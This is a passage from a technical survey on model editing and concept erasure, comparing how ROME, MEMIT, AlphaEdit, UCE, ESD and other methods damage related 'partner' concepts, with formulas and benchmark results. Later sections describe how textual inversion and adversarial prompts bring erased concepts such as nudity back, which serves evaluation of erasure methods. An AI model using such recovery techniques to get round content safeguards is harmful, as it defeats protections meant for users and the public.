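$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_B)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_B)^\top}{k_B^\top C^{-1} k_B}, \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

The matrix $C$ holds the second moments of the keys, which measure how heavily the model uses each direction in key space. Nobody has a list of everything a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia. They computed $k_B$ by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. They did need some optimisation to find $v_*$, a vector that makes the model give the new answer. The optimisation penalised changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a".

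### How much of the edit reaches the partner

Suppose that "cup" is the target and "saucer" the partner, with key $k_A$. Multiplying the change in the matrix by the partner's key gives

$$(\hat W - W)\,k_A = \frac{k_B^\top C^{-1} k_A}{k_B^\top C^{-1} k_B}\,(v_* - Wk_B).$$

The vector in brackets is the whole change made for "cup", and the fraction is the share of it that "saucer" also receives. This fraction serves as a damage ratio within this one matrix. For example, if $C$ is the identity matrix and the two keys have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, the fraction is 0.6, so "saucer" receives 60% of the change.

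Giving the partner more weight in $C$ reduces this share. Let $C = I + \beta\,k_Ak_A^\top$, where $\beta$ is the extra weight on "saucer". The share becomes

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\beta\,(1-\rho^2)}.$$

| Extra weight β on the partner | Share reaching it at ρ = 0.6 | Share reaching it at ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

At a cosine of 0.6, a modest weight protects "saucer" almost completely, but at 0.99 a third of the change still reaches it even with a weight of 99. Increasing $\beta$ can also make the edit affect other keys more, because the edit relies more on the part of cup's key that is perpendicular to saucer's. At a cosine of 0.6, that part has length 0.8, and another key of length 1 pointing in that direction would receive up to 1.25 times the change made for "cup", compared with 0.8 times when $\beta$ is zero. The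 same amplification factor, $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, limits the oblique projection.

Giving the target extra weight makes no difference, because it rescales the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The partner's protection depends on how often its key and similar keys appear in the Wikipedia sample, so a rare partner gets little protection.

The formula has no term for how often the two concepts occur together, so co-occurrence matters only if it made their keys overlap. But a transformer's key for "saucer" also depends on the preceding words, and it probably overlaps more with the key for "cup" after "a cup and" than when "saucer" stands alone.

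MEMIT, ROME's successor from 2023, inserts thousands of associations at once and spreads the edit over several layers. It trades the new associations off against the old ones instead of enforcing the new ones exactly. With $K_1$ and $V_1$ for the new keys and values and $K_0$ for the stored keys, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its basic solution as

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

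With the keys from the first example and $K_0K_0^\top$ equal to the identity, a single edit gives the target 50% of the intended change and the partner 30%. The trade-off weakens the edit for both concepts, but the partner still receives 0.6 times as much change as the target.

### What happens to neighbouring facts

To test edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. Each comes with neighbours, other subjects for which the original answer is true. If an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, for example, the neighbours would be other sights in Paris. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about neighbours for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one. Random guessing would score about 50%.

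When making one edit at a time, ROME lowered the score only from 78.1% to 75.4% on GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 78.9% on the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered it to 40.4% on GPT-2 XL and 10.3% on GPT-J.

These small losses partly reflect the prompts, which never mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, put the edited statement in front of each neighbour prompt and called the new test CounterFact+. They also tested the unedited model, since any model may repeat an answer it has just read. The scores for GPT-J were:

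| Model | Neighbour prompt alone | After the edited statement |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

ROME scored only 4 points below the unedited model on the original prompts but 30 points below it on the new ones. Its score of 0.33 on the new prompts means that the edited model preferred the inserted answer for most neighbours. In one of the paper's illustrations, a smaller model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completes even "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt mentions the Louvre first.

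The overlap formula does not cover this kind of damage, because it describes only the edit's effect on the neighbour's own key. A likely explanation is that the edited matrix writes an unusually strong value at the word "Louvre", and attention carries it to later words. An edit to "cup" could therefore leave "a saucer" intact but spoil "a cup and saucer".

The neighbourhood score also compares just two answers. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed that mentioning the Louvre also made words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", more likely. They therefore added a measure of how far the whole distribution of next words moves:

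$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)},$$

where $P$ is the distribution before the edit and $P^*$ the one after it. On GPT-J, putting the edited statement first raised this measure about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT.

### Do similar gradients predict the damage?

Some facts ought to change with an edit. If an editor makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model might be expected to infer that he speaks Arabic. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict when an edit spreads to a related fact in this way. For a fact $x$ with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact $y$, they computed

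$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big),$$

which is high when the same changes to the parameters $\theta$ would alter both answers.

This measure is closely related to key overlap. For one matrix and one position in the text, the gradient is $g\,k^\top$, where $g$ describes how the answer depends on the matrix's output. The cosine of two such gradients is

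$$\cos(g_x,g_y)\,\cos(k_x,k_y).$$

Two facts therefore have similar gradients when their keys overlap and their answers also depend on the output in the same way.

Among facts that should change, GradSim correlated at up to 0.85 with how well the edit spread. The spread had little to do with logic. Models edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria answered "Syria" even to the prompt "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", and tended to give the same answer when asked which language he speaks. The gradients for the plain and negated citizenship statements were very similar.

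Among facts that should stay the same, however, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability, so the measure failed to predict collateral damage. This is possibly because they made the edits with ROME and MEMIT, which use $C$ to protect common keys, while the plain cosine of the gradients does not account for this protection. The overlap formula is exact for a single matrix, but nobody seems to have shown that it predicts which facts a whole model will lose.

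### Editing only in unused directions

Fang and colleagues' method, AlphaEdit, blocks the route through overlapping keys. They collect keys $K_0$ for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the *null space*, the directions that none of these keys uses. To do so, they decompose $K_0K_0^\top$ into its eigenvectors and keep those whose eigenvalues are practically zero, in a matrix $\hat U$. The projection $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ then restricts any change $\Delta$ to the unused directions, so that

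$$(W+\Delta P)\,K_0 = WK_0.$$

In theory, if saucer's key is in the sample, the edit cannot change its value, however large $\Delta$ is. In practice, the value still changes somewhat, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and Fang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.01 as zero.

The edit can only use the part of the target's key that lies outside the stored directions. If cup's key has a cosine of 0.6 with saucer's, at most 0.8 of its length remains, and other stored keys may cover some of that. For an everyday concept, the sample may contain the target itself or several closely related concepts, which leaves very little of the key for the edit to use.

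After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit had a neighbourhood score of 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 49.4% for ROME, both about what guessing would give. But the unedited model scored 89.5%, so editing with AlphaEdit still removed more than half of the model's lead over chance. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and a neighbour's key may lie partly outside the directions they span. On the zsRE benchmark, AlphaEdit's specificity score did not fall (31.9% before, 32.6% after), but Meng and colleagues had warned that this score detects damage poorly because the facts it tests are mostly unrelated to the edited ones.

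Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores and then tried the method on newer models, again with 2,000 edits:

| Model | Successful edits (%) | Neighbourhood score before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.3 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 97.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 91.7 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
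| Gemma-2-2B | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |

The same formula did little harm in Qwen2.5 and failed on both counts in Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalising step that Gemma-2 applies after each MLP, which would prevent a change in the matrix from having a proportional effect. A sixth model, Phi-3, could hardly tell true from false answers even before editing, so its results are not very informative. All of these models are small and date from 2024.

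After 5,000 edits, scores for both the edited facts and their neighbours were close to 50% in all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested at this scale. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J's scores rose again to 97.8% for edited facts and 62.2% for neighbours, which Suresh and Hariharan cannot explain. Correcting one fact about cups would take far fewer than 5,000 edits, but removing everything a model has learned about cups might take a very large number.

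### Replacing a fact and deleting a concept

Most of these tests replace one fact with another, which limits what they reveal about removing a concept. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", even if it could still produce "Paris" in other circumstances. ROME is also designed to keep the concept. Its penalty on "[subject] is a" is meant to preserve the model's general idea of the subject while one property changes, whereas someone deleting "cup" wants to remove that idea.

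CounterFact's neighbours are also of limited use. They are subjects that share an attribute with the edited one, so they mainly test whether an edit affects similar subjects. A saucer would count as a cup's neighbour only if the edited fact were true of both.

Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. Removing what the model associates with "cup" may therefore not stop it from mentioning cups when the prompt contains "saucer". This is a defect if the goal is to remove cups altogether, but it could be an advantage if the goal is to remove only the link, because ROME could change what the model associates with "saucer" while the penalty protects the rest of the concept.

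Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, tested AlphaEdit as a way of deleting facts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also measured how well the model retained other facts about the same subjects, chosen because they don't help infer the deleted ones. For example, a model made to forget Einstein's Nobel Prize should still know his birthplace. AlphaEdit raised the forgetting score for direct questions from 0.074 to 0.487, where 1 is complete forgetting, but lowered the score on retained facts from 0.728 to 0.514. The damage ratio, which is the drop in retention divided by the gain in forgetting, was about 0.52.

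### The same formula in image generators

Image generators offer a more direct test, because there engineers do use closed-form edits to remove whole concepts. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, apply the least-squares idea to the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, through which the prompt enters the picture. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to preserve (unrelated to AlphaEdit's projection), each concept represented by its text vector $c$. With $W$ for either matrix, it minimises

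$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2 .$$

To erase a concept, they set $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_*$, where $c_*$ is the text vector of an anchor. An artist's name might then produce what "art" used to produce, and "nudity" what the empty prompt produced. The solution is

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

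For a single target, this reduces to MEMIT's formula, with text vectors in place of keys. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which develops a sparse version of UCE, describes a third term that ensures the inverse exists and helps preserve other concepts. If that term adds an identity matrix, as in UCE's predecessor TIME, the earlier arithmetic applies. At a cosine of 0.6, an edit without a preserve list moves the target's output 50% of the way to its anchor and changes the partner's output by 30% of the target's full shift to its anchor. Adding the partner to a preserve list reduces these figures to 45% and 16%. Giving the target more weight can complete the erasure, but it increases the change to the partner in the same proportion.

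The list protects only the vector for "saucer" that the engineers computed from a particular prompt. The word's vector can differ in another prompt, such as "a cup and saucer", so the protection may be partial there.

Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes from Stable Diffusion one at a time, without a preserve list. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while recognition of the other nine rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. This is encouraging, but the classes, which include a church, a French horn and a golf ball, seldom appear in the same picture. When they erased artists in bulk, image quality held up with 100 erased, but with 500 erased, FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4, even with another 500 artists on the preserve list.

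In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) repeated object removal with UCE on newer image generators. A vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the requested object. The damage ratios below use the unedited model's average accuracy as the baseline for both columns.

| Generator | Unedited accuracy (%) | Target after UCE (%) | Other objects after UCE (%) | Damage ratio |
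|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3 | 15.6 | 82.2 | 0.15 |
| Flux | 95.3 | 12.6 | 82.3 | 0.16 |
| Infinity-2B | 95.6 | 27.5 | 69.3 | 0.39 |
| Infinity-8B | 96.4 | 24.7 | 69.4 | 0.38 |

Gandikota and colleagues found no harm, but that result did not carry over, at least in this implementation. These figures are averages over objects in general, and the loss for a habitual partner could be larger. When Kumar and colleagues removed several concepts one after another, the damage accumulated.

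The BLOCK method kept accuracy on other objects between 84.5% and 96.6%. It replaces the layer between the text encoder and the generator with a network that represents each token by 32 active features. It then redirects all the features active for the target's name so that they give the output of an empty prompt. A partner concept that shares some of those features would therefore lose them too.

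### The kept-subspace operator

Upman and colleagues also protect listed concepts, but their kept-subspace operator changes no weights. It edits the value vectors in cross-attention while the generator runs. An earlier method, AdaVD, records the target's value vector $t$ and subtracts from each prompt's value vector $v$ the component along $t$. Upman and colleagues replace $t$ with a direction $d$ that avoids the concepts to be kept:

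$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{d^\top v}{d^\top d}\,d, \qquad d = \Big(\tfrac1M B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t .$$

The rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts. Upman and colleagues call these anchors, although here they mark what to keep rather than where to redirect the target. The factor $\delta$ is a gate that switches the edit on when $v$ is similar enough to $t$. The *shrinkage parameter* $\gamma$ controls how strongly the retained concepts affect $d$. When $\gamma$ is very large, $d$ points along $t$ and the method becomes AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ becomes the part of $t$ perpendicular to all the retained vectors, and the edit leaves any combination of those vectors unchanged.

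A small example shows the drawback. Suppose "saucer" is the only retained concept, the vectors have length 1, the cosine between target and partner is 0.6, and the gate is fully open.

| Shrinkage γ | Length of "saucer" left | Length of "cup" left |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| near 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Fully protecting the saucer leaves 0.60 of the cup's vector, all of it pointing along the saucer's. The prompt "a cup" might then produce a faint saucer. The kept-subspace operator removes the target incompletely but, unlike an oblique projection, amplifies nothing.

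In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the operator usually changed other concepts less than AdaVD did, as measured by FID. When Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89, compared with 13.11 under AdaVD, and the erasure was also more thorough. Erasing Van Gogh gave an FID of 4.80 for Caravaggio, compared with 6.84 under AdaVD, but a slightly higher FID for Andy Warhol, 8.59 compared with 8.36. Erasing two cartoon characters at once weakened the erasure of one of them, Mickey Mouse.

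According to the CLIP scores in the paper's appendix, erasing Snoopy lowered SpongeBob's score from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left it at 27.3. Mickey Mouse's score fell from 26.5 to 23.9. By this measure, the operator harmed other characters more than the method it improves on. Upman and colleagues treat these scores as secondary. The low SpongeBob score may be an error, since it was 27.2 when they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, but until someone explains it, the evidence for better preservation is weaker than the FID scores suggest.

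Erasure is sensitive to the choice of $\gamma$. For Bruce Lee, a value of 0.10 erased practically nothing, leaving the CLIP score at 30.0, close to the unedited model's 30.8. At 0.20, the score dropped to 17.2.

The choice of retained concepts also matters. With anchors related to Bruce Lee, the CLIP score for the target was 22.9, compared with 17.2 for a bank chosen to be separate from him. The FID for Tom Cruise was also worse, at 10.0 against 6.5. Upman and colleagues conclude that anchors too close to the target protect part of it. They recommend a bank that shares the target's general structure but not its identity. This advice is hard to follow when removing one of two paired concepts, because the concept most in need of protection is closely tied to the target.

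## Fine-tuning image generators to erase one of a pair

Most erasure methods for image generators, apart from closed-form edits such as UCE, train the model further. They often use a loss function that *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* introduced for ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion). ESD needs only the target's name, not pictures or a list of concepts to keep.

### What ESD trains the model to predict

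ESD aims to make a picture less likely the better it fits the target. Let $P^*(x)$ be the probability that the original model generates picture $x$, and $P^*(c \mid x)$ the probability that the prompt $c$ describes it. The new model should follow

$$P(x) \propto \frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities. But the difference between its noise predictions with and without the prompt indicates which changes to a picture would make the prompt fit better, so the division turns into a subtraction of that difference.

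Training uses two copies of the network. One stays frozen (parameters $\theta^*$) and the other learns (parameters $\theta$). At each step the learning copy starts from noise and partly denoises a picture for the prompt "lock". The frozen copy then predicts the remaining noise twice, once with the prompt "lock" and once with the empty prompt. The learning copy predicts it once, with the prompt "lock", and the loss compares that prediction with a combination of the frozen copy's two. Leaving out the time step,

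$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The difference in square brackets, $d$, is the one that classifier-free guidance amplifies, but here it is subtracted instead of added. The original prediction for "lock" is the empty-prompt prediction plus $d$, and the copy being trained has to match the empty-prompt prediction minus $\eta d$. With $\eta = 1$, the prediction moves by $2d$, twice as far as it would if the engineers had redirected "lock" to the empty prompt. After 1,000 updates on one picture each, the word "lock" steers a picture away from whatever it used to add.

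### How the loss reaches the partner

The direction $d$ represents what the word "lock" adds to the original model's output. If that model often draws a key beside a lock, $d$ points partly towards keys, and the learning copy is trained to avoid both. That alone would only stop the prompt "lock" from producing keys, which would be harmless.

Erasure also degrades the output for the prompt "key" because that prompt passes through the same weights, and nothing in the loss preserves its output. *CRCE* (2025) identifies this as ESD's main limitation, since the method removes the target without accounting for related concepts.

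A rough model shows how the two effects combine. Treat the whole network as one matrix $W$ that turns a text vector into a noise prediction. If gradient descent trains $W$ on the target's vector $c_B$ alone until the target's output has changed by $\Delta_B$, the output for the partner's vector $c_A$ changes by

$$\frac{c_A \cdot c_B}{\|c_B\|^2}\,\Delta_B .$$

For vectors of equal length, the fraction is their cosine ρ. The closed-form edits have the same leak, but they also correct for stored concepts, which this method does not. Suppose ρ is 0.6, $\eta$ is 1, and the prompt "lock" adds one unit of lock and half a unit of key to a picture. The prompt "key" then loses 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6 units of key. If it added one unit before fine-tuning, it now adds 0.4.

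Co-occurrence can affect both factors in this product, by bringing the text vectors closer together and by putting keys into the pictures of locks. If either factor were zero, the key itself would remain intact. For example, if the pictures of locks contained no keys, the prompt "key" would steer away from locks but still produce a whole key. A real network has many layers and is far from linear, so the arithmetic only illustrates the mechanism.

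Damage to the partner also depends on which layers are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the others. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* compared two pictures of cars, one generated with "car" in the prompt and one without. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while self-attention, which lets regions of the image exchange information, contributed in both cases. In the paper's sample pictures, erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed features of his style from other artists' work, while ESD-x left their work almost unchanged. ESD-u is therefore riskier when the partner shares visual features with the target.

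### Erasers that train against an attacker

Removing the response to one word leaves other routes to the target. Besides asking for a lock in other words, people can use *textual inversion*, which takes a few pictures of the target and searches for an artificial word vector $v$ that makes the model reproduce them:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, v)\big\|_2^2 .$$

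The model's weights stay fixed during this search. If some vector still produces good locks, the model has kept much of what it needs to draw them.

Several newer methods search during training for inputs that bring the target back, then block them. AdvUnlearn finds prompts that make the edited model draw the target and trains on them with ESD's objective. It changes the text encoder, which processes every prompt. Receler also trains on adversarial prompts, but it inserts small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers and is designed to change only the part of the picture where the target appears. STEREO runs textual inversion repeatedly to collect vectors that bring the target back, then uses them to find the direction to erase.

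Prompting for a target's habitual partner is an obvious way to make the model produce the target again. If a prompt about an old key in a door tends to produce a lock, an adversarial search may find that prompt, and training will then push the model away from what it produces, including the key. AdvUnlearn has a retain set, but according to Amara and colleagues it deliberately leaves out prompts relevant to the target, so it probably doesn't protect the partner.

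Textual inversion creates a further problem, because the vector has to reproduce whole pictures. A vector learned from pictures of nude people must describe people as well as nudity, so erasing everything it stands for will remove some of both. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) similarly warns that methods that learn from reference pictures may suppress unrelated concepts with a similar shape or pose. These explanations fit the results below, but the experiments do not test them separately.

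### EraseBench's results for pairs

Amara and colleagues applied five methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD, AdvUnlearn and Receler rely on training, UCE is a closed-form edit, and MACE combines a closed-form edit with a small trained module for each target. For three pairs they give the share of the partner's pictures in which CLIP recognised the partner:

| Method | Key, after erasing "lock" (%) | Moon, after erasing "sun" (%) | Saucer, after erasing "cup" (%) |
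|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98 | 73 | 87 |
| UCE | 83 | 70 | 80 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72 | 56 | 68 |
| ESD | 59 | 62 | 79 |
| MACE | 50 | 51 | 74 |
| Receler | 30 | 36 | 80 |

The key lost an average of 39 points across the five methods, the moon 18 and the saucer 11. Each figure is based on roughly a hundred pictures, so a small loss such as UCE's three points on the moon could be chance. The larger differences are less likely to be chance, and the methods rank differently depending on the object. Receler did the most damage to the key and the moon but was among the least damaging to the saucer, where AdvUnlearn did worst.

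The methods rank differently on distortion scores. AdvUnlearn left more recognisable keys than MACE, but its pictures in the "lock" test scored slightly worse (66 against 73). The margins of error are about five and four points respectively, so this reversal is tentative.

EraseBench covers other relations besides pairs. Its look-alikes include cats and tigers, and its artists have similar styles, such as Monet and Pissarro. These are the damage ratios that follow from its averages:

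| Method | Look-alikes | Pairs | Artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| MACE | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| ESD | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Receler | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Every method damages paired concepts less than it damages artists, and every method except Receler damages them about as much as look-alikes. The damage is also less than in the group the benchmark calls "subset and superset", which mostly consists of things of the same kind, such as crocodile and alligator or latte and espresso. The ratios in that group were 0.36 for MACE, 0.42 for AdvUnlearn and 0.70 for Receler.

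UCE's ratio of 0.03 is low even though it removed most of the targets. In the pairs, it cut recognition of the target from 88% to about 19%, while average recognition of the partner fell by only 2.4 points. Receler, AdvUnlearn and MACE, the three adversarial or trained methods that erased the target most thoroughly, cut its recognition to between 9% and 11%. Some of their extra damage may come from erasing more of the target, but a tenfold difference in the ratio suggests that much of it comes from the method.

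### Why EraseBench cannot isolate co-occurrence

EraseBench is too small and too mixed to show that co-occurrence does no special harm, even though the results for pairs and look-alikes are similar. It lists seven ordinary pairs and four sensitive ones. A language model instructed to look for "semantically entangled" concepts helped to pick them, and people then checked that image generators could draw them. Amara and colleagues did not count how often the two members of a pair appear together in captions.

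Several of the pairs also look alike. Cats and dogs both have fur, four legs and a tail, pens and pencils have nearly the same shape, and a protest may be hard to tell from a riot. The sun and the moon are both bright discs in the sky, and although people often name them together, they seldom appear in the same photograph. Erasing one concept in such a pair could damage the other because the two look alike, because they occur together, or both.

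The clearest cases conflict. A key looks nothing like a padlock and lost the most of the three partners. A saucer looks little like a cup and rarely appears without one, yet it lost the least. A better test would use partners that resemble their targets equally but have different PMI values. Qu and Xie's caption counts show that collecting such values is feasible.

### A person after nudity, stars after Van Gogh

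Kim and colleagues chose their partners from concepts that appear in generated pictures of the target, so their tests come closer to co-occurrence as an image generator has learned it. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CARE scores below, where 1 means that CLIP ranked the partner first in every picture, are for five of the models they compared:

| Method | Person, after erasing nudity | Stars, after erasing Van Gogh | Fresh water, after erasing the tench |
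|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

MACE removed nudity from all the test pictures while almost fully preserving "person", but it nearly destroyed "stars" when it removed Van Gogh. Co-occurrence alone can't explain this, because a picture of nudity always contains a person, so "person" should have fared worst with every method. The actual reason is unclear. STEREO badly harmed all three partners, although its low score for "person" partly reflects degraded figures that human annotators could still make out. The AdvUnlearn score for "person" is also uncertain, because it was 0.80 with a different encoder, though that figure may be a misprint.

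The best evidence that damage is avoidable, at least with ordinary prompts, comes from erasing the tench, a freshwater fish. Two other fine-tuning methods, SalUn and EraseDiff, reduced the share of pictures with a recognisable tench from 96.8% to 0% and 0.2% respectively. "Fresh water" scored 0.96 and 0.93 afterwards, almost the same as before. Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue in *GrOCE* that overlapping parameters make perfectly precise removal infeasible in practice. For example, they say attempts to erase Van Gogh's style tend to damage "impressionism" and "brushstroke". The tench is a counterexample if removal only means that prompting with the target's name no longer produces the target. Brushwork is also part of what makes a style recognisable, so some of the loss in their example may be part of removing the style itself.

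But textual inversion brought the tench back in 92% of SalUn's pictures and 87% of EraseDiff's, compared with 98% for the unedited model, so both methods had mostly suppressed the fish rather than removed it. STEREO held recovery to 3.6%, and "fresh water" fell to 0.62. Textual inversion also recovered nudity in 62% of MACE's pictures, compared with 20% of STEREO's.

However, doing more damage to the partner doesn't always make removal more thorough. AdvUnlearn lost far more of "person" than MACE did, yet textual inversion recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn slightly more often (65%). After the removal of Van Gogh, MACE had the lowest score for stars but a high recovery rate of 52%, while ESD kept 0.77 for stars with a recovery rate of only 13%. ReCARE, which Kim and colleagues propose, did well at both protecting the partner and resisting recovery. The trade-off between these goals is therefore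 weaker than the contrast between SalUn and STEREO suggests.

Kim and colleagues also tested nine related words after removing nudity, such as "woman", "human" and "mannequin". The results for AdvUnlearn varied widely:

| Prompt word | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|
| lady | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| woman | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| girl | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| person | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| human | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| mistress | 0.04 | 0.14 |

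A model that draws a recognisable woman for "woman" can still draw a person. AdvUnlearn seems to have damaged the link between certain words and the picture more than the ability to draw people, which would fit a method that retrains the text encoder. STEREO lowered the scores for every word, so it probably damaged that ability too. Kim and colleagues do not give the unedited model's scores for the nine extra words, but ReCARE scored at least 0.91 on all of them, so the words are not too hard for the test.

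Each of these three targets has one main partner, which can be unrepresentative. If the researchers had chosen "woman" instead of "person", AdvUnlearn would have looked almost harmless.

### Damage is mostly local and differs by direction

To map which concepts an erasure affects, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, took 25 kinds of object in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one at a time, redirecting it to the empty prompt, then generated 500 pictures of each of the 25. If $G_0(j)$ is the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised object $j$ before the erasure, and $G_e(j)$ the share after the erasure of $e$, the effect is

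$$\Delta(e,j) = G_0(j) - G_e(j).$$

The values of $\Delta$ form a map with an arrow from each erased concept to each concept that its erasure harms. Most strong arrows connect concepts in the same group. Erasing the English springer, a spaniel, removed it completely and also lowered recognition of the other dogs, but recognition of most vehicles and instruments stayed the same. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity had little effect on most of the 25 objects.

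The map is also asymmetric, in that erasing $e$ may harm $j$ more than erasing $j$ harms $e$. The angle between two concepts cannot explain this by itself, because it is the same in both directions. In the rough model of ESD above, the fraction of the change that reaches the partner also depends on the length of the target's vector, so erasing the concept with the shorter vector passes a larger share of the change to the other. Another possible cause is that the generator has learned one concept less securely.

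Some results support the second explanation. Whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased, the model became worse at drawing the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells) and the oboe. The original model had drawn each of them recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most others. When they repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the bell cote was again easily damaged, as was the projector. If the partner is a rare object that the model draws unreliably, erasing an unrelated concept may damage it too. A researcher without an unrelated control could mistake this damage for an effect of the pairing.

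Because Bui and colleagues grouped objects by kind, their map shows that damage spreads among similar objects, but not whether it also spreads between different objects that often appear together, such as from a lock to a key. In a few of their groups, such as orchestral instruments, the objects both resemble one another and appear together.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found much more widespread damage, though it also decreased with distance from the erased concept. The study used 5,056 prompts that combine everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car". Six erasure methods, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, reduced recognition of everything outside the erased concept from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Damage was greater for concepts whose CLIP text vectors were closer to the target's and for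 prompts that differed from the target's in fewer attributes.

These large average losses are hard to reconcile with the nearly unchanged vehicles and instruments in Bui and colleagues' tests. Descriptive words may explain part of the difference. When the target is "red car", for example, prompts such as "red bus" share a word with it, and the training may weaken the response to "red". Descriptive words can also be applied to the wrong object when a prompt names both concepts. After erasing "couch", Saha and colleagues asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, and the plant was blue. They report that this leakage of attributes increased by 17% to 26%, depending on the method. Similarly, a prompt for a rusty lock and a key might produce a rusty key, which a test that only looks for a key would count as a success.

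Erasing several concepts can also do cumulative damage to a concept related to all of them. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) notes that erasing many kinds of bird, such as macaws and bald eagles, degrades the general concept "bird". An engineer who removes padlocks, door locks and bicycle locks one after another might similarly damage the concept "key" each time.

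### When the partner brings the target back

A prompt for the partner can also recall the erased target. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) removed Van Gogh's style with a method called SPM and then asked for "A painting of starry night." The picture still looked like a Van Gogh, which they attribute to the phrase and the style often occurring together.

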